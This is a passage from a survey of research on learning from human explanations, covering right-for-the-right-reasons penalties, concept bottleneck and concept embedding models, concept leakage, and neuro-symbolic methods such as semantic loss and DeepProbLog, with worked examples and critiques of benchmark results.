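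Heat maps of the parts of each image that influenced the output showed that the network identified infected discs by the nutrient gel under them, even when the leaf had spots. The gel under infected discs reflected light slightly differently, but this difference would not help a farmer identify infected plants in a field.

A plant biologist examined the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained the network with the penalty. The network's heat maps then covered only leaf tissue, and on infected discs they often highlighted the spots.

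They had no images without the gel, so they tested the network on copies in which a uniform filler replaced the background. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for healthy and infected leaves, for which guessing would give 50%:

| Background in the test images | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original gel | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
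| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered the score by 4 points on the original images, where the shortcut helps. On the altered images it raised the score by 6 or 32 points, depending on the filler, so the results show that the correction helps but not how much it would help on leaves in a field. For a network that used ordinary colour images, none of the values of $\lambda_1$ tried, from 0.1 to 1,000, made it ignore the background completely.

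The biologist contributed domain knowledge in the sense that Jamnik's claim requires, and she could express it in one rule because the outline of a leaf is easy to separate from the gel. The researchers had a mask for every image, so they could also have cut out the backgrounds before training. Schramowski and colleagues argue for interaction because the user doesn't have to know the right reasons beforehand. She can look at what the model has learned and reject what is wrong. That is a good argument for showing her the explanations, but once she has found the problem, the penalty still has to work better than cutting out the backgrounds.

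They also tested the penalty on photographs like the horse pictures Schmid describes, in which a model can get the answer from a source tag. The corrected model no longer relied on the tag, but its accuracy across five kinds of animals and vehicles fell from 78% to 73%. The horse pictures in the test set also had tags, so some of that loss may again come from no longer using a shortcut that worked.

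### Better explanations without better answers

Because of this problem with accuracy, Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the irrelevant area an explanation highlights. They call this the wrong-reason score, and lower is better. These are the scores on the decoy digits, measured with three explanation methods. One of them, Grad-CAM, is the heat-map method that Schramowski and colleagues used on the leaves.

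| Training | Derivatives | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Penalty on derivatives | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

Each penalty nearly eliminates the patch from the explanations it acts on but reduces it much less in the others. The corrected network will therefore look better to a user who checks it with the explanation method used in training than to one who uses another method. The network trained with the penalty on derivatives did as well on the test images as one that had never seen a patch, so LIME's remaining highlights may be errors. But a user who had only just discovered a shortcut would not have such a test for it.

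For a harder problem, Friedrich and colleagues used photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside the lesion. They left the images with patches out of the test set. No method raised accuracy above the uncorrected network's 88.4%. With the penalty on Grad-CAM, accuracy stayed the same while the Grad-CAM wrong-reason score fell from 35.2% to 0.9%. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the methods are useful even when accuracy doesn't improve. They write that the scores fell for every method on every dataset, but their figures include exceptions. For example, counterexamples raised the Grad-CAM score on the skin images from 35.2% to 36.6%.

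On the skin images, after the penalty had reduced the network's use of the coloured patches, the heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut that the researchers hadn't known about. A doctor could mark those corners next, but until she does, the penalty doesn't stop the network from replacing one shortcut with another. A method that rewards attention to the lesion produced better-looking heat maps on these images. But on the decoy clothing images it left accuracy at 58.2%, no better than without correction, because a network can attend to the right area and still use the patch.

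Recent results on everyday photographs are less encouraging. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label the person in a photograph as male or female, a task in which models often rely on stereotyped surroundings. They used 1,830 photographs and tried counterexamples, the penalty and a combination of both, with outlines of the person in place of a user's corrections. The uncorrected network was right on 74.6% of the test photographs, and accuracy was lower in 20 of the 22 settings with corrections. The best setting raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or about two of the 257 test photographs.

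The largest loss in accuracy was nearly 12 points, though Satriani and colleagues describe the losses as slight. The explanations improved in many settings. In one, their overlap with the person's outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while accuracy fell to 66.1%. The test photographs probably contain the same stereotyped surroundings as the training ones, so here too a network may lose accuracy by giving up a shortcut. Measuring how much of the loss this explains would require a test set free of such cues.

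They also hoped to divide the errors more evenly between men and women. In the two settings that came closest to an even split, the explanations overlapped with the person less than the uncorrected network's did, so better explanations don't account for that improvement. The outlines included clothing, so the corrections could not have taught the network to ignore stereotyped clothes.

### Text and generative models

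Marking a region of an image is a natural way to show what is irrelevant, but Schramowski and colleagues found right and wrong reasons harder to define for text. Ross and colleagues give examples from a model that sorted online posts into atheist and Christian discussions. It associated Christianity with "church", which is sensible, and with "13", which is not. It also associated "friends" with Christianity and "freedom" with atheism, and reasonable experts could disagree about whether to correct either.

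Teso and Kersting avoided such arguments when they tested CAIPI on the same kind of posts. A statistical procedure chose about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated user corrected explanations that highlighted any other words. The model's explanations consistently improved by this standard. Because the standard came from the data, the experiment tests only whether corrections can pass information to the model and leaves open whether people have useful information to give.

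Lampinen and colleagues extended learning from explanations to large language models in 2022. The correction loop is harder to apply to these models than to a classifier, because a paragraph of generated text has no single right label, and a user can't easily mark the parts of a vast training set that led to it.

One solution is to have a generative model produce something that people can inspect and correct. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), users teach a system an activity by demonstrating and narrating it. The system builds a program of the activity and explains it with its own narrated demonstration, which the users then correct. The programs became 16.7% more complete on average in a study with 20 participants, most of whom had time for only one round of corrections. The system still explains and the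 user still corrects, as in the original loop, but the user corrects a description of an activity instead of marking pixels.

### What simulated users leave out

Except in that study, these results depend on corrections that nobody had to work out case by case. Teso and Kersting assume for simplicity that corrections are "correct and complete", and acknowledge that real ones may be neither. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, says that machines get "high-quality, informed feedback" in return for their explanations. In a benchmark, the corrections are high-quality from the start because a program copies them from the known position of the patch.

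Friedrich and colleagues tested what happens when the corrections are worse. Some simulated users marked only the top half of each patch, and others marked an unrelated area near the edge of the image. On the decoy clothing, accuracy changed by these amounts compared with the uncorrected network, in percentage points:

| Method | Whole patch marked | Half marked | Unrelated area marked |
|---|---|---|---|
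| Penalty on derivatives | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| Penalty on influence functions | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |

The last two methods are penalties that use other kinds of explanation. Only the penalty on derivatives behaves as it should, so Friedrich and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the methods are generally robust. Counterexamples lose most of their benefit when the user misses half the patch, because the other half still reveals the answer in every copy. The penalty on influence functions makes the network much worse when the marks are irrelevant. With contextual decomposition, useless marks produce two-thirds of the improvement that correct ones do, so most of the benefit does not depend on the user's knowledge.

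Even the worst of these users made harmless mistakes, because the unrelated area contained neither the patch nor the clothing. But a doctor who wrongly marks the ragged border of a mole as irrelevant would teach the network to ignore a sign of cancer. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) studies unreliable teachers in a related form of learning. It describes an algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its number of wrong predictions, and the limit depends on how often the teacher breaks the rules of the exchange. The guarantee is not useful without knowing how often real experts would break them. The order in which experts see the cases may also affect their corrections, an effect studied in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025).

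Marking a feature as irrelevant is sometimes the wrong correction. Ross and colleagues recall a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because those with asthma had received better care. A doctor would spot the mistake, but marking asthma as irrelevant would teach the model to ignore a condition that puts patients in greater danger. The doctor needs a way to specify that asthma raises risk, which Ross and colleagues list as future work.

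Simulated corrections also take no human time. In Friedrich and colleagues' main experiments on decoy images, each of the 60,000 training images had its own mask. At ten seconds per mask, a person would need about 167 hours to make them all. A few dozen corrections would take minutes, which makes the penalty on derivatives much more practical. But researchers found that number by drawing at random from a complete set of correct masks, for a shortcut that was in every image. If a shortcut appears in one photograph in a hundred, a doctor might look at a few dozen photographs without seeing it.

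She also has to notice it when it does appear, a step that the simulated user skips. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' examples, the uncorrected network clearly depended on the patch, but the Grad-CAM heat map didn't highlight it. A real user would have seen a right answer with a plausible explanation and moved on. Schramowski and colleagues surveyed people about their trust in a learning system, but those participants only watched it learn and didn't correct it.

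The way the loop selects cases can make shortcuts even harder to notice. If the program shows the user only cases the model is uncertain about, she may never see the shortcuts behind its confident predictions, whether right or wrong. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020), by Popordanoska and colleagues, instead proposes letting the user choose which cases to teach, guided by *global* explanations, which summarise a model's behaviour as a whole. A summary such as "images with a patch of shade 80 are 7s" would reveal the decoy without anyone having to come across the right image. But a summary has to leave things out to be readable, and it might omit a shortcut that affects only one photograph in a hundred.

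## Benchmarks of models that reason through human concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named concepts, such as whether a mole's border is regular or ragged, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Correcting a concept can therefore change the answer without retraining. A doctor can also see how the model classified the border, whereas a heat map may show only that the network responded to it.

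Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. The model has two parts:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c),$$

where $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept values $\hat c$, and $f$ turns those values into the answer $\hat y$.

### How one correction changes an answer

Suppose a program predicts three concepts for each mole, as numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 2.5 and answers "malignant" if the score is above zero. The weights here are invented:

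| Concept | Weight | Program's value | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 2 | 0.1 | **1** |
| Wider than 6 mm | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Several colours | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Score | | −0.4 (benign) | 1.4 (malignant) |

The doctor sees that the border is ragged and changes its value from 0.1 to 1, which adds $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ to the score and flips the answer. If she had changed the value for colours from 0.7 to 1, the score would have risen only to −0.1, and the answer would still be "benign". How much she helps therefore depends on which concept she checks.

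Koh and colleagues tested such models on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The X-ray model predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then grades the arthritis from 0 to 3. The bird model predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then names one of 200 species. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues thought this hinted that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but said careful studies with people would have to confirm it.

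In these tests, a program supplied the true value of each concept. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the tests assume that experts never misidentify a concept. The bird labels come from a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them. A correction can therefore give the model information about the species that a person looking at one photograph would not have.

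Concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models still misidentified between 48% and 50%. Many species have black wings, so a bottleneck model learns to recognise black wings against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one of them.

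### Accuracy and interpretability

There are several ways to train the two parts. In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the true concepts and never sees $g$'s predictions until the model is in use. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer, $L_C$ measures the error in each concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training lets the concept values drift from their named meanings if that improves the answers. On the birds, it gave an error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. But when Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ too low on the X-rays, replacing the model's concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse.

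Models lose more accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two moles have the same border, width and colours, a program that scores them only on these concepts has to give them the same score, even if one has a bluish sheen that would alarm a dermatologist. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023) trained a bottleneck model on the birds with all 112 attributes and then with only 22, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

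Concept embedding models, which Jamnik's group introduced in 2022, are a remedy for this. They represent each concept by vectors, lists of 16 numbers in the group's experiments, instead of a single number. For concept $i$, the model computes from the image one vector $\mathbf u_i$ for the case that the concept is present and another, $\mathbf v_i$, for the case that it is absent. It also predicts the probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

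$$\mathbf m_i = \hat p_i\,\mathbf u_i + (1-\hat p_i)\,\mathbf v_i.$$

If the model gives the irregular border a probability of 0.1, the mixture is one-tenth "irregular" vector and nine-tenths "regular" vector. The doctor's correction sets $\hat p_i$ to 1, which leaves only the "irregular" vector. Because the model computes both vectors from the image, they can also encode details that nobody listed, such as the sheen. Reducing the number of attributes from 112 to 22 lowered a concept embedding model's accuracy on the birds only from 79% to 76%.

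Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained the model to use corrections, by setting each $\hat p_i$ to its true value a quarter of the time. On photographs of celebrities, labelled with six of the eight attributes that determined the answer, the model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. A few deliberately wrong corrections did not reduce its accuracy much. They suggest that the "wrong" vector still carries useful information about the image, which would mean that the vector labelled "regular border" describes more than the border.

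### Training a model to use help

Random practice has two weaknesses. It penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty, and it treats every concept as equally worth correcting. *Learning to Receive Help* proposes *intervention-aware* training, which rehearses a sequence of up to six corrections on each training image. The loss for the answers compares the prediction at the start, $\hat y_0$, with the prediction after $T$ corrections, $\hat y_T$:

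$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\text{CE}(y,\hat y_0) + \gamma^T\,\text{CE}(y,\hat y_T)}{1+\gamma^T}.$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. With $\gamma = 1.1$, the value the researchers used, an error after six corrections counts about 1.8 times as much as the same error at the start.

An extra part of the model learns which concept to ask about next. The training program knows the right answer, so it can try out every possible correction and find the one that would most increase that answer's probability. The selector doesn't have the right answer, so it learns to imitate this choice from the model's current concept vectors, which include any corrections so far, and a record of which concepts have already been corrected. The total loss is

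$$L = \lambda_{\text{roll}}L_{\text{roll}} + L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}}L_{\text{concept}},$$

where $L_{\text{roll}}$ penalises the selector for choosing a different concept from the best one, and $L_{\text{concept}}$ penalises wrong concepts.

For the birds, the researchers sorted the 112 attributes into 28 groups, such as wing colour, and corrected a whole group at a time. These are the percentages of species identified correctly:

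| Model and order of corrections | None | 7 groups | 14 groups | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck, random | 75.0 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Concept embeddings, random | 79.0 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| Intervention-aware, random | 78.0 | 88.5 | 96.1 | 99.9 |
| Intervention-aware, own selector | 78.0 | 94.1 | 99.2 | 99.9 |

Over the first seven groups, each correction added on average 1.2 points to the plain model's accuracy, 0.7 to the concept embedding model's, and 1.5 to the intervention-aware model's. When the selector chose the groups, the gain rose to 2.3 points. The selector matters less than this gain suggests, because asking about the concepts it predicted with the least certainty brought the same model to 93.4% after seven groups. An existing selection rule called CooP reached 94.7%, but needed up to twice the computing time.

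The differences are larger on the celebrity photographs, where the concepts are incomplete. Correcting all six attributes raised the plain model's accuracy from 24% to 29%, the concept embedding model's from 31% to 48%, and the intervention-aware model's from 38% to 70%.

Training a model to respond to corrections also makes it respond to wrong ones. When the researchers deliberately entered wrong values, the intervention-aware model's accuracy dropped sharply after only a handful. It dropped further when the selector chose the concepts, because the selector picks those with the most influence on the answer, where errors do the most damage. Intervention-aware training is therefore a good choice for a specialist who is nearly always right, but risky for someone more likely to make mistakes, such as a tired junior doctor.

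### Leakage

The main criticism of concept-based models is *leakage*, which occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a program gives an irregular border the value 0.95 in photographs from a cancer clinic and 0.80 in photographs from a family doctor's surgery. Both values count as "yes", so a test of concept accuracy doesn't detect the difference. But $f$ can learn to use it to predict malignancy, because moles photographed at the cancer clinic are more often malignant. The doctor then reads "irregular border" as the reason for a prediction that depends partly on where the photograph was taken. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts "male" from the name of a basketball team encoded in the concept "young".

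Researchers measure leakage by comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Concept $i$ has *task leakage* if

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $\hat C_i$ is the predicted concept, $C_i$ the true one and $Y$ the right answer. If knowing whether a border is truly irregular removes 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, and the program's value for the border removes 0.5 bits, the other 0.2 bits must come from something else. *Inter-concept leakage* is extra information in one concept's value about the other concepts.

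*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* proposes a more practical test. It trains one simple classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the model's concept values. If the second does better, the model's values contain information about the answer that the true concepts don't.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, from one training run each. The model with the lowest score, 0.002, leaks so little because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested another measure on artificial data, where they could control the causes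 of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

Concept embeddings leak more than single numbers because a vector can hold more unlisted details. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that embeddings may therefore be less interpretable than the plain models they were meant to improve on. It also describes a stricter design, in which $f$ receives only a yes or a no for each concept. In the mole example, 0.95 and 0.80 would both become 1, and $f$ could no longer tell the clinic from the surgery. But the model would also lose the sheen and any other unlisted detail.

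In a different reply, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in Jamnik's group suggest that leakage may be a "healthy byproduct" of richer representations, because a vector, unlike a single number, still carries its extra information after a correction. On a leakage score from 0% to 100%, they measured 21% for the plain model on the birds, 43% for concept embeddings and 46% for the intervention-aware model. Their figures only partly support the suggestion. The intervention-aware model leaked more than the concept embedding model on four of five tasks, but on the fifth, the birds with 22 attributes, it leaked less and still gained more from corrections.

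The same task shows that a concept's name can leave out much of the information a model uses. With all 22 attributes set to their true values, a bottleneck model that had learned species from true attributes alone identified 70% of the birds, while the intervention-aware model identified 97%. Much of the difference must come from details in the vectors that the 22 names don't cover. Those details help someone who only wants the right species. But the argument for explainability requires people to see the reasons for an answer, and here a user could check every listed concept, find them all correct, and still not know what decided the answer.

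### Images unlike the training data

Leakage also causes problems when a model receives an unfamiliar kind of image. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random black and white specks to test photographs and then corrected the predicted concepts. In a plain bottleneck model, each correction replaces a number with a fixed value, so the specks have no influence once every concept has been set. In a concept embedding model, the corrected vector still comes from the speckled image and may be unlike any the model was trained on. Even with every concept correct, this model was much less accurate than on clean photographs, a problem the researchers call *leakage poisoning*.

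Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part $\bar{\mathbf c}_i$, which is the same for every image, and a part $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image. It reduces the second part when the model is uncertain about the concept:

$$\mathbf c_i = \bar{\mathbf c}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i(x).$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 0 when $\hat p_i$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.5. At $\hat p_i = 0.95$ the model keeps about 71% of the image-dependent part, and at $\hat p_i = 0.6$ only about 3%. This works because speckled images usually make the model less certain. If the model were confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, the formula would keep the misleading details.

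Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues sensibly propose that, after a correction, any such model should do at least as well as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. MixCEM usually met this minimum standard on speckled images, but the other models that let extra information through did not. On one set of animal photographs, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than that of concept embeddings.

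MixCEM is still far from reliable without an expert's corrections. On the bird dataset with a reduced list of attributes, adding specks to 5% of the pixels cut accuracy without corrections from 75% to 30% for MixCEM and from 74% to 24% for the concept embedding model. The researchers also point out that an expert can't correct a concept if the image is too damaged to see it.

MixCEM fell short of the minimum standard on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The dataset's 143 concepts did not come from human annotators, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, judged which ones applied to each photograph. Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several methods that use language models to generate and refine concepts instead. MixCEM predicted the CIFAR-10 concepts with a score of 73%,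 where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, compared with 93% for the concepts that people had chosen for the animal photographs.

The researchers attribute the shortfall to errors in CLIP's labels. These errors also affect the simulated expert, because each "correction" on CIFAR-10 replaces the model's concept prediction with CLIP's label. Using a language model to name the concepts makes these models much easier to build, but the concepts count as human domain knowledge only if someone who knows the field has checked both the names and the labels.

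### When people are unsure

Experts are not always certain, even when people have chosen the concepts. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* tests what happens when uncertain labels replace perfect ones. Katherine Collins, Jamnik and their co-authors first simulated the uncertainty, using chest X-rays and sums of handwritten digits. Models trained only on definite labels gained much less from uncertain corrections, even when the uncertainty was low. Training on uncertain labels helped, as long as they were not too uncertain.

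They then looked at the original bird labels, whose annotators had marked each judgement as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". They had to convert these words into numbers for the model, and the number chosen for "probably" sometimes changed its accuracy greatly. How they spread the doubt across the possible answers also mattered. An annotator who marked a beak's shape as "probably" may have ruled out "rounded" and been hesitating between "dagger" and "pointed". Treating her as unsure about every shape made her corrections much less useful.

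To avoid such guesswork, Collins and colleagues asked 89 people recruited online to give percentages. Each person labelled all 28 groups of attributes for two photographs, which produced 4,984 labels. About half the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong. The participants tended to give unlikely attributes too low a probability and likely ones too high, often rounding to 0% or 100%. Most were reasonably well calibrated, meaning their percentages roughly matched how often they were right, but a few were very far off. Answers were judged against the typical bird of the species, so someone who honestly reported doubt about a hidden tail could get a worse score.

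Concept embedding models struggled when the researchers used these labels as corrections. Some labels turned a wrong answer into a right one, and others did the reverse, even when a program that knew the right species chose which concept to correct. Models trained on uncertain labels did somewhat better but still lost accuracy. The participants never saw a model's predictions, so the experiment tests the quality of their labels, not whether they would have noticed a mistaken concept. They were members of the public, and ornithologists would probably have labelled wing shapes better. But even an expert cannot see a tail hidden behind a branch, and Collins and colleagues argue that forcing people to give a definite answer in such cases may be worse than recording their uncertainty, even if it is poorly calibrated.

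## Benchmarks of models given human rules and proofs

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, but it usually learns from data how those concepts lead to an answer. In many fields, people already know the rules for that step. For example, a traffic code states when a car must stop, so a network shouldn't have to learn this from thousands of photographs. Researchers supply this knowledge as background rules, as a penalty during training, as a layer of logic on top of a network, or as a written proof that guides a theorem prover. They have tested all four methods mainly on benchmarks.

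### Rules as background knowledge

*Inductive logic programming* is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns logical rules from examples. *Learning Description Logic Ontologies. Five Approaches. Where Do They Stand?* (2021) describes the general setting, in which the program receives background knowledge $B$, written in logic, and examples that people have labeled positive or negative. It searches for a hypothesis $H$ such that $B$ and $H$ together imply every positive example and no negative example.

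Suppose a pharmacist tells the program that warfarin and heparin are anticoagulants, and that aspirin and ibuprofen are anti-inflammatories. She then gives it four pairs of drugs:

| Pair | Raises the risk of bleeding? |
|---|---|
| Warfarin and aspirin | Yes |
| Heparin and ibuprofen | Yes |
| Heparin and paracetamol | No |
| Ibuprofen and paracetamol | No |

The program can conclude that a pair is risky if it contains both an anticoagulant and an anti-inflammatory. The third pair rules out the simpler idea that any anticoagulant makes a pair risky, and the fourth rules out the same idea about anti-inflammatories. The rule also covers warfarin with ibuprofen, which was not among the examples. Without the pharmacist's two categories, the program could do little more than memorise the pairs.

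An expert can also state things that no dataset contains, such as the rule in the 2021 paper that every human has a human parent. Any finite family tree includes people whose parents are missing, so the data alone would suggest that the rule is false.

*XAI-LAW* (2026), which applies logic programming to legal decisions, repeats an argument by Stephen Muggleton and Luc De Raedt that ordinary machine learning has difficulty using substantial background knowledge. In *Turning 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) write that it also needs a lot of data, and they survey logic programs that generalise from few examples. They also describe a shift from background knowledge written by hand to background knowledge learned by the program. This saves experts' time, but less of the knowledge then comes from people. The learned rules are still written in a readable form, although only experiments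 can show whether people understand them.

### Rules as a penalty

Logic programs of this kind work with stated facts, but many problems start from pixels. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) train an ordinary neural network with a logical rule by adding a term to its loss function. This term, the *semantic loss*, is large when the network's outputs are unlikely to satisfy the rule.

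Suppose a network gives three diagnoses the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a doctor knows that exactly one of them is true. The semantic loss treats the three outputs as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the cases that satisfy the rule:

| The only true diagnosis | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Second | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
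| Third | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Total | | 0.582 |

The loss is $-\log 0.582 \approx 0.54$. In general, for a rule $\alpha$ and output probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$L^s(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \text{ satisfies } \alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0} (1-p_i),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. If the network became more confident and gave the diagnoses 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the loss would fall to about 0.10. It would fall just as far if the 0.95 belonged to the wrong diagnosis, because the rule doesn't specify which one is true.

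The calculation needs no label, so the network can learn from images that nobody has labelled. Xu and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, the small pictures of clothing. Each picture shows exactly one of ten kinds of garment. These are the percentages of test pictures classified correctly:

| Labelled pictures | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
| 500 | 78.1 | 89.5 |
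| 1,000 | 80.9 | 89.7 |
| All | 89.9 | 89.8 |

A network trained with the rule and 500 labels did almost as well as one trained on the full set of labels. The rule made no difference to accuracy when every picture had a label, because a network that fits all the labels already satisfies the rule.

On handwritten digits with 100 labels, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Much of this gain may not come from the rule, since an older penalty that only rewards confident predictions reached 96.3%. Xu and colleagues also set aside 10,000 of the original training images for validation. If they used those labels to tune the method, it needed more than 100 labels.

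Harder rules are a better test. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections missing. In another, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others. The rules required a connected path between the right points and a proper ranking. The figures are percentages:

| Task | Obeys the rule | Entirely right | Individual parts right |
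|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, without the rule | 7.0 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| Paths, with the rule | 69.9 | 28.5 | 83.1 |
| Rankings, without the rule | 2.7 | 1.0 | 75.8 |
| Rankings, with the rule | 55.3 | 13.6 | 72.4 |

The improvement is large, and it shows that a network can fail badly at a task even when it gets most of the parts right. But 30% of the paths still broke the rule, and most of the paths that obeyed it were incorrect.

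### Rules as a layer over a network

The semantic loss affects only training. Once the network is in use, nothing checks its answers against the rule. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, keep the rule in use by having the network estimate the probabilities of basic facts, from which a logic program calculates the probability of the answer. If $x$ is the image, $y$ an answer and $c$ a combination of facts, then

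$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \text{ that implies } y} P(c \mid x).$$

Suppose the driving rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go", and the network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.2 and a red light a probability of 0.9. The probability of "stop" is then the sum of 0.18 for both, 0.02 for only a pedestrian and 0.72 for only a red light, which is 0.92. An answer that contradicts the rule always gets a probability of zero.

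If the right answer is "stop", the training program calculates how changing each of the two probabilities would affect the 0.92, then adjusts the network's weights to raise it. People therefore have to label only the answers, not the pedestrians and red lights.

Manhaeve and colleagues trained their system on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. They supplied the rule for addition, and the network had to learn to read the digits. The system learned faster than an ordinary network that had to learn the sums directly, and it became more accurate. It could also add three-digit numbers without further training, though somewhat less accurately because errors in reading the digits accumulate. The ordinary network couldn't handle numbers of a different length.

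In another test, DeepProbLog received a standard method for sorting a list, but without the rule for deciding whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of four numbers, it sorted lists of 8 and 64 numbers with 100% accuracy. Differentiable Forth, an earlier system that also received most of the method, scored 49% and 21%. Differentiable Forth had reached 100% when trained on shorter lists, so DeepProbLog's advantage was partly that it coped better with longer training examples.

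*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that DeepProbLog also allows more expressive rules than the semantic loss does. For example, one rule can cover any two images of digits, so there is no need to list every case. This takes more computing time, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of facts. On the sorting task, training took 11 seconds with lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six.

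### Right answers from the wrong concepts

If we swap the two probabilities in the driving example, giving the pedestrian 0.9 and the red light 0.2, the probability of "stop" is still 0.92. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light therefore gets the same score in training as one that recognises both correctly. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The model's answers are right and obey every rule, but its concepts mean the wrong things. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues analysed such shortcuts systematically in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) and concluded that they cast doubt on the trustworthiness and interpretability of existing systems.

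The strongest criticism of giving rules to networks is that a model can follow the rules and reach the right answer using the wrong concepts, which undermines the reasons for giving it rules. For example, a driving model might stop when a pedestrian crosses but give "red light" as its reason. A passenger who sees no red light might correct that concept to "no". If she doesn't also notice that the model has missed the pedestrian, the model will apply the rule and output "go", so her accurate correction will have made the answer dangerous.

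The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) gives another example, in which engineers might reuse the trained network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when pedestrians are in the road. Tests with the original rule would not have revealed the problem, since every answer was right.

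Marconato and colleagues do not regard such a model as useless, because someone who wants only correct answers to the original task loses nothing. The harm comes when people read the model's concepts, correct them or use them elsewhere, and these uses matter most for Jamnik's claim.

### When shortcuts exist

In simple cases, we can count the shortcuts. Let $\alpha$ be a map from the true combination of concepts to the combination the model outputs. The number of shortcuts is the number of maps that give the right answer for every combination in the training data, minus one for the intended map.

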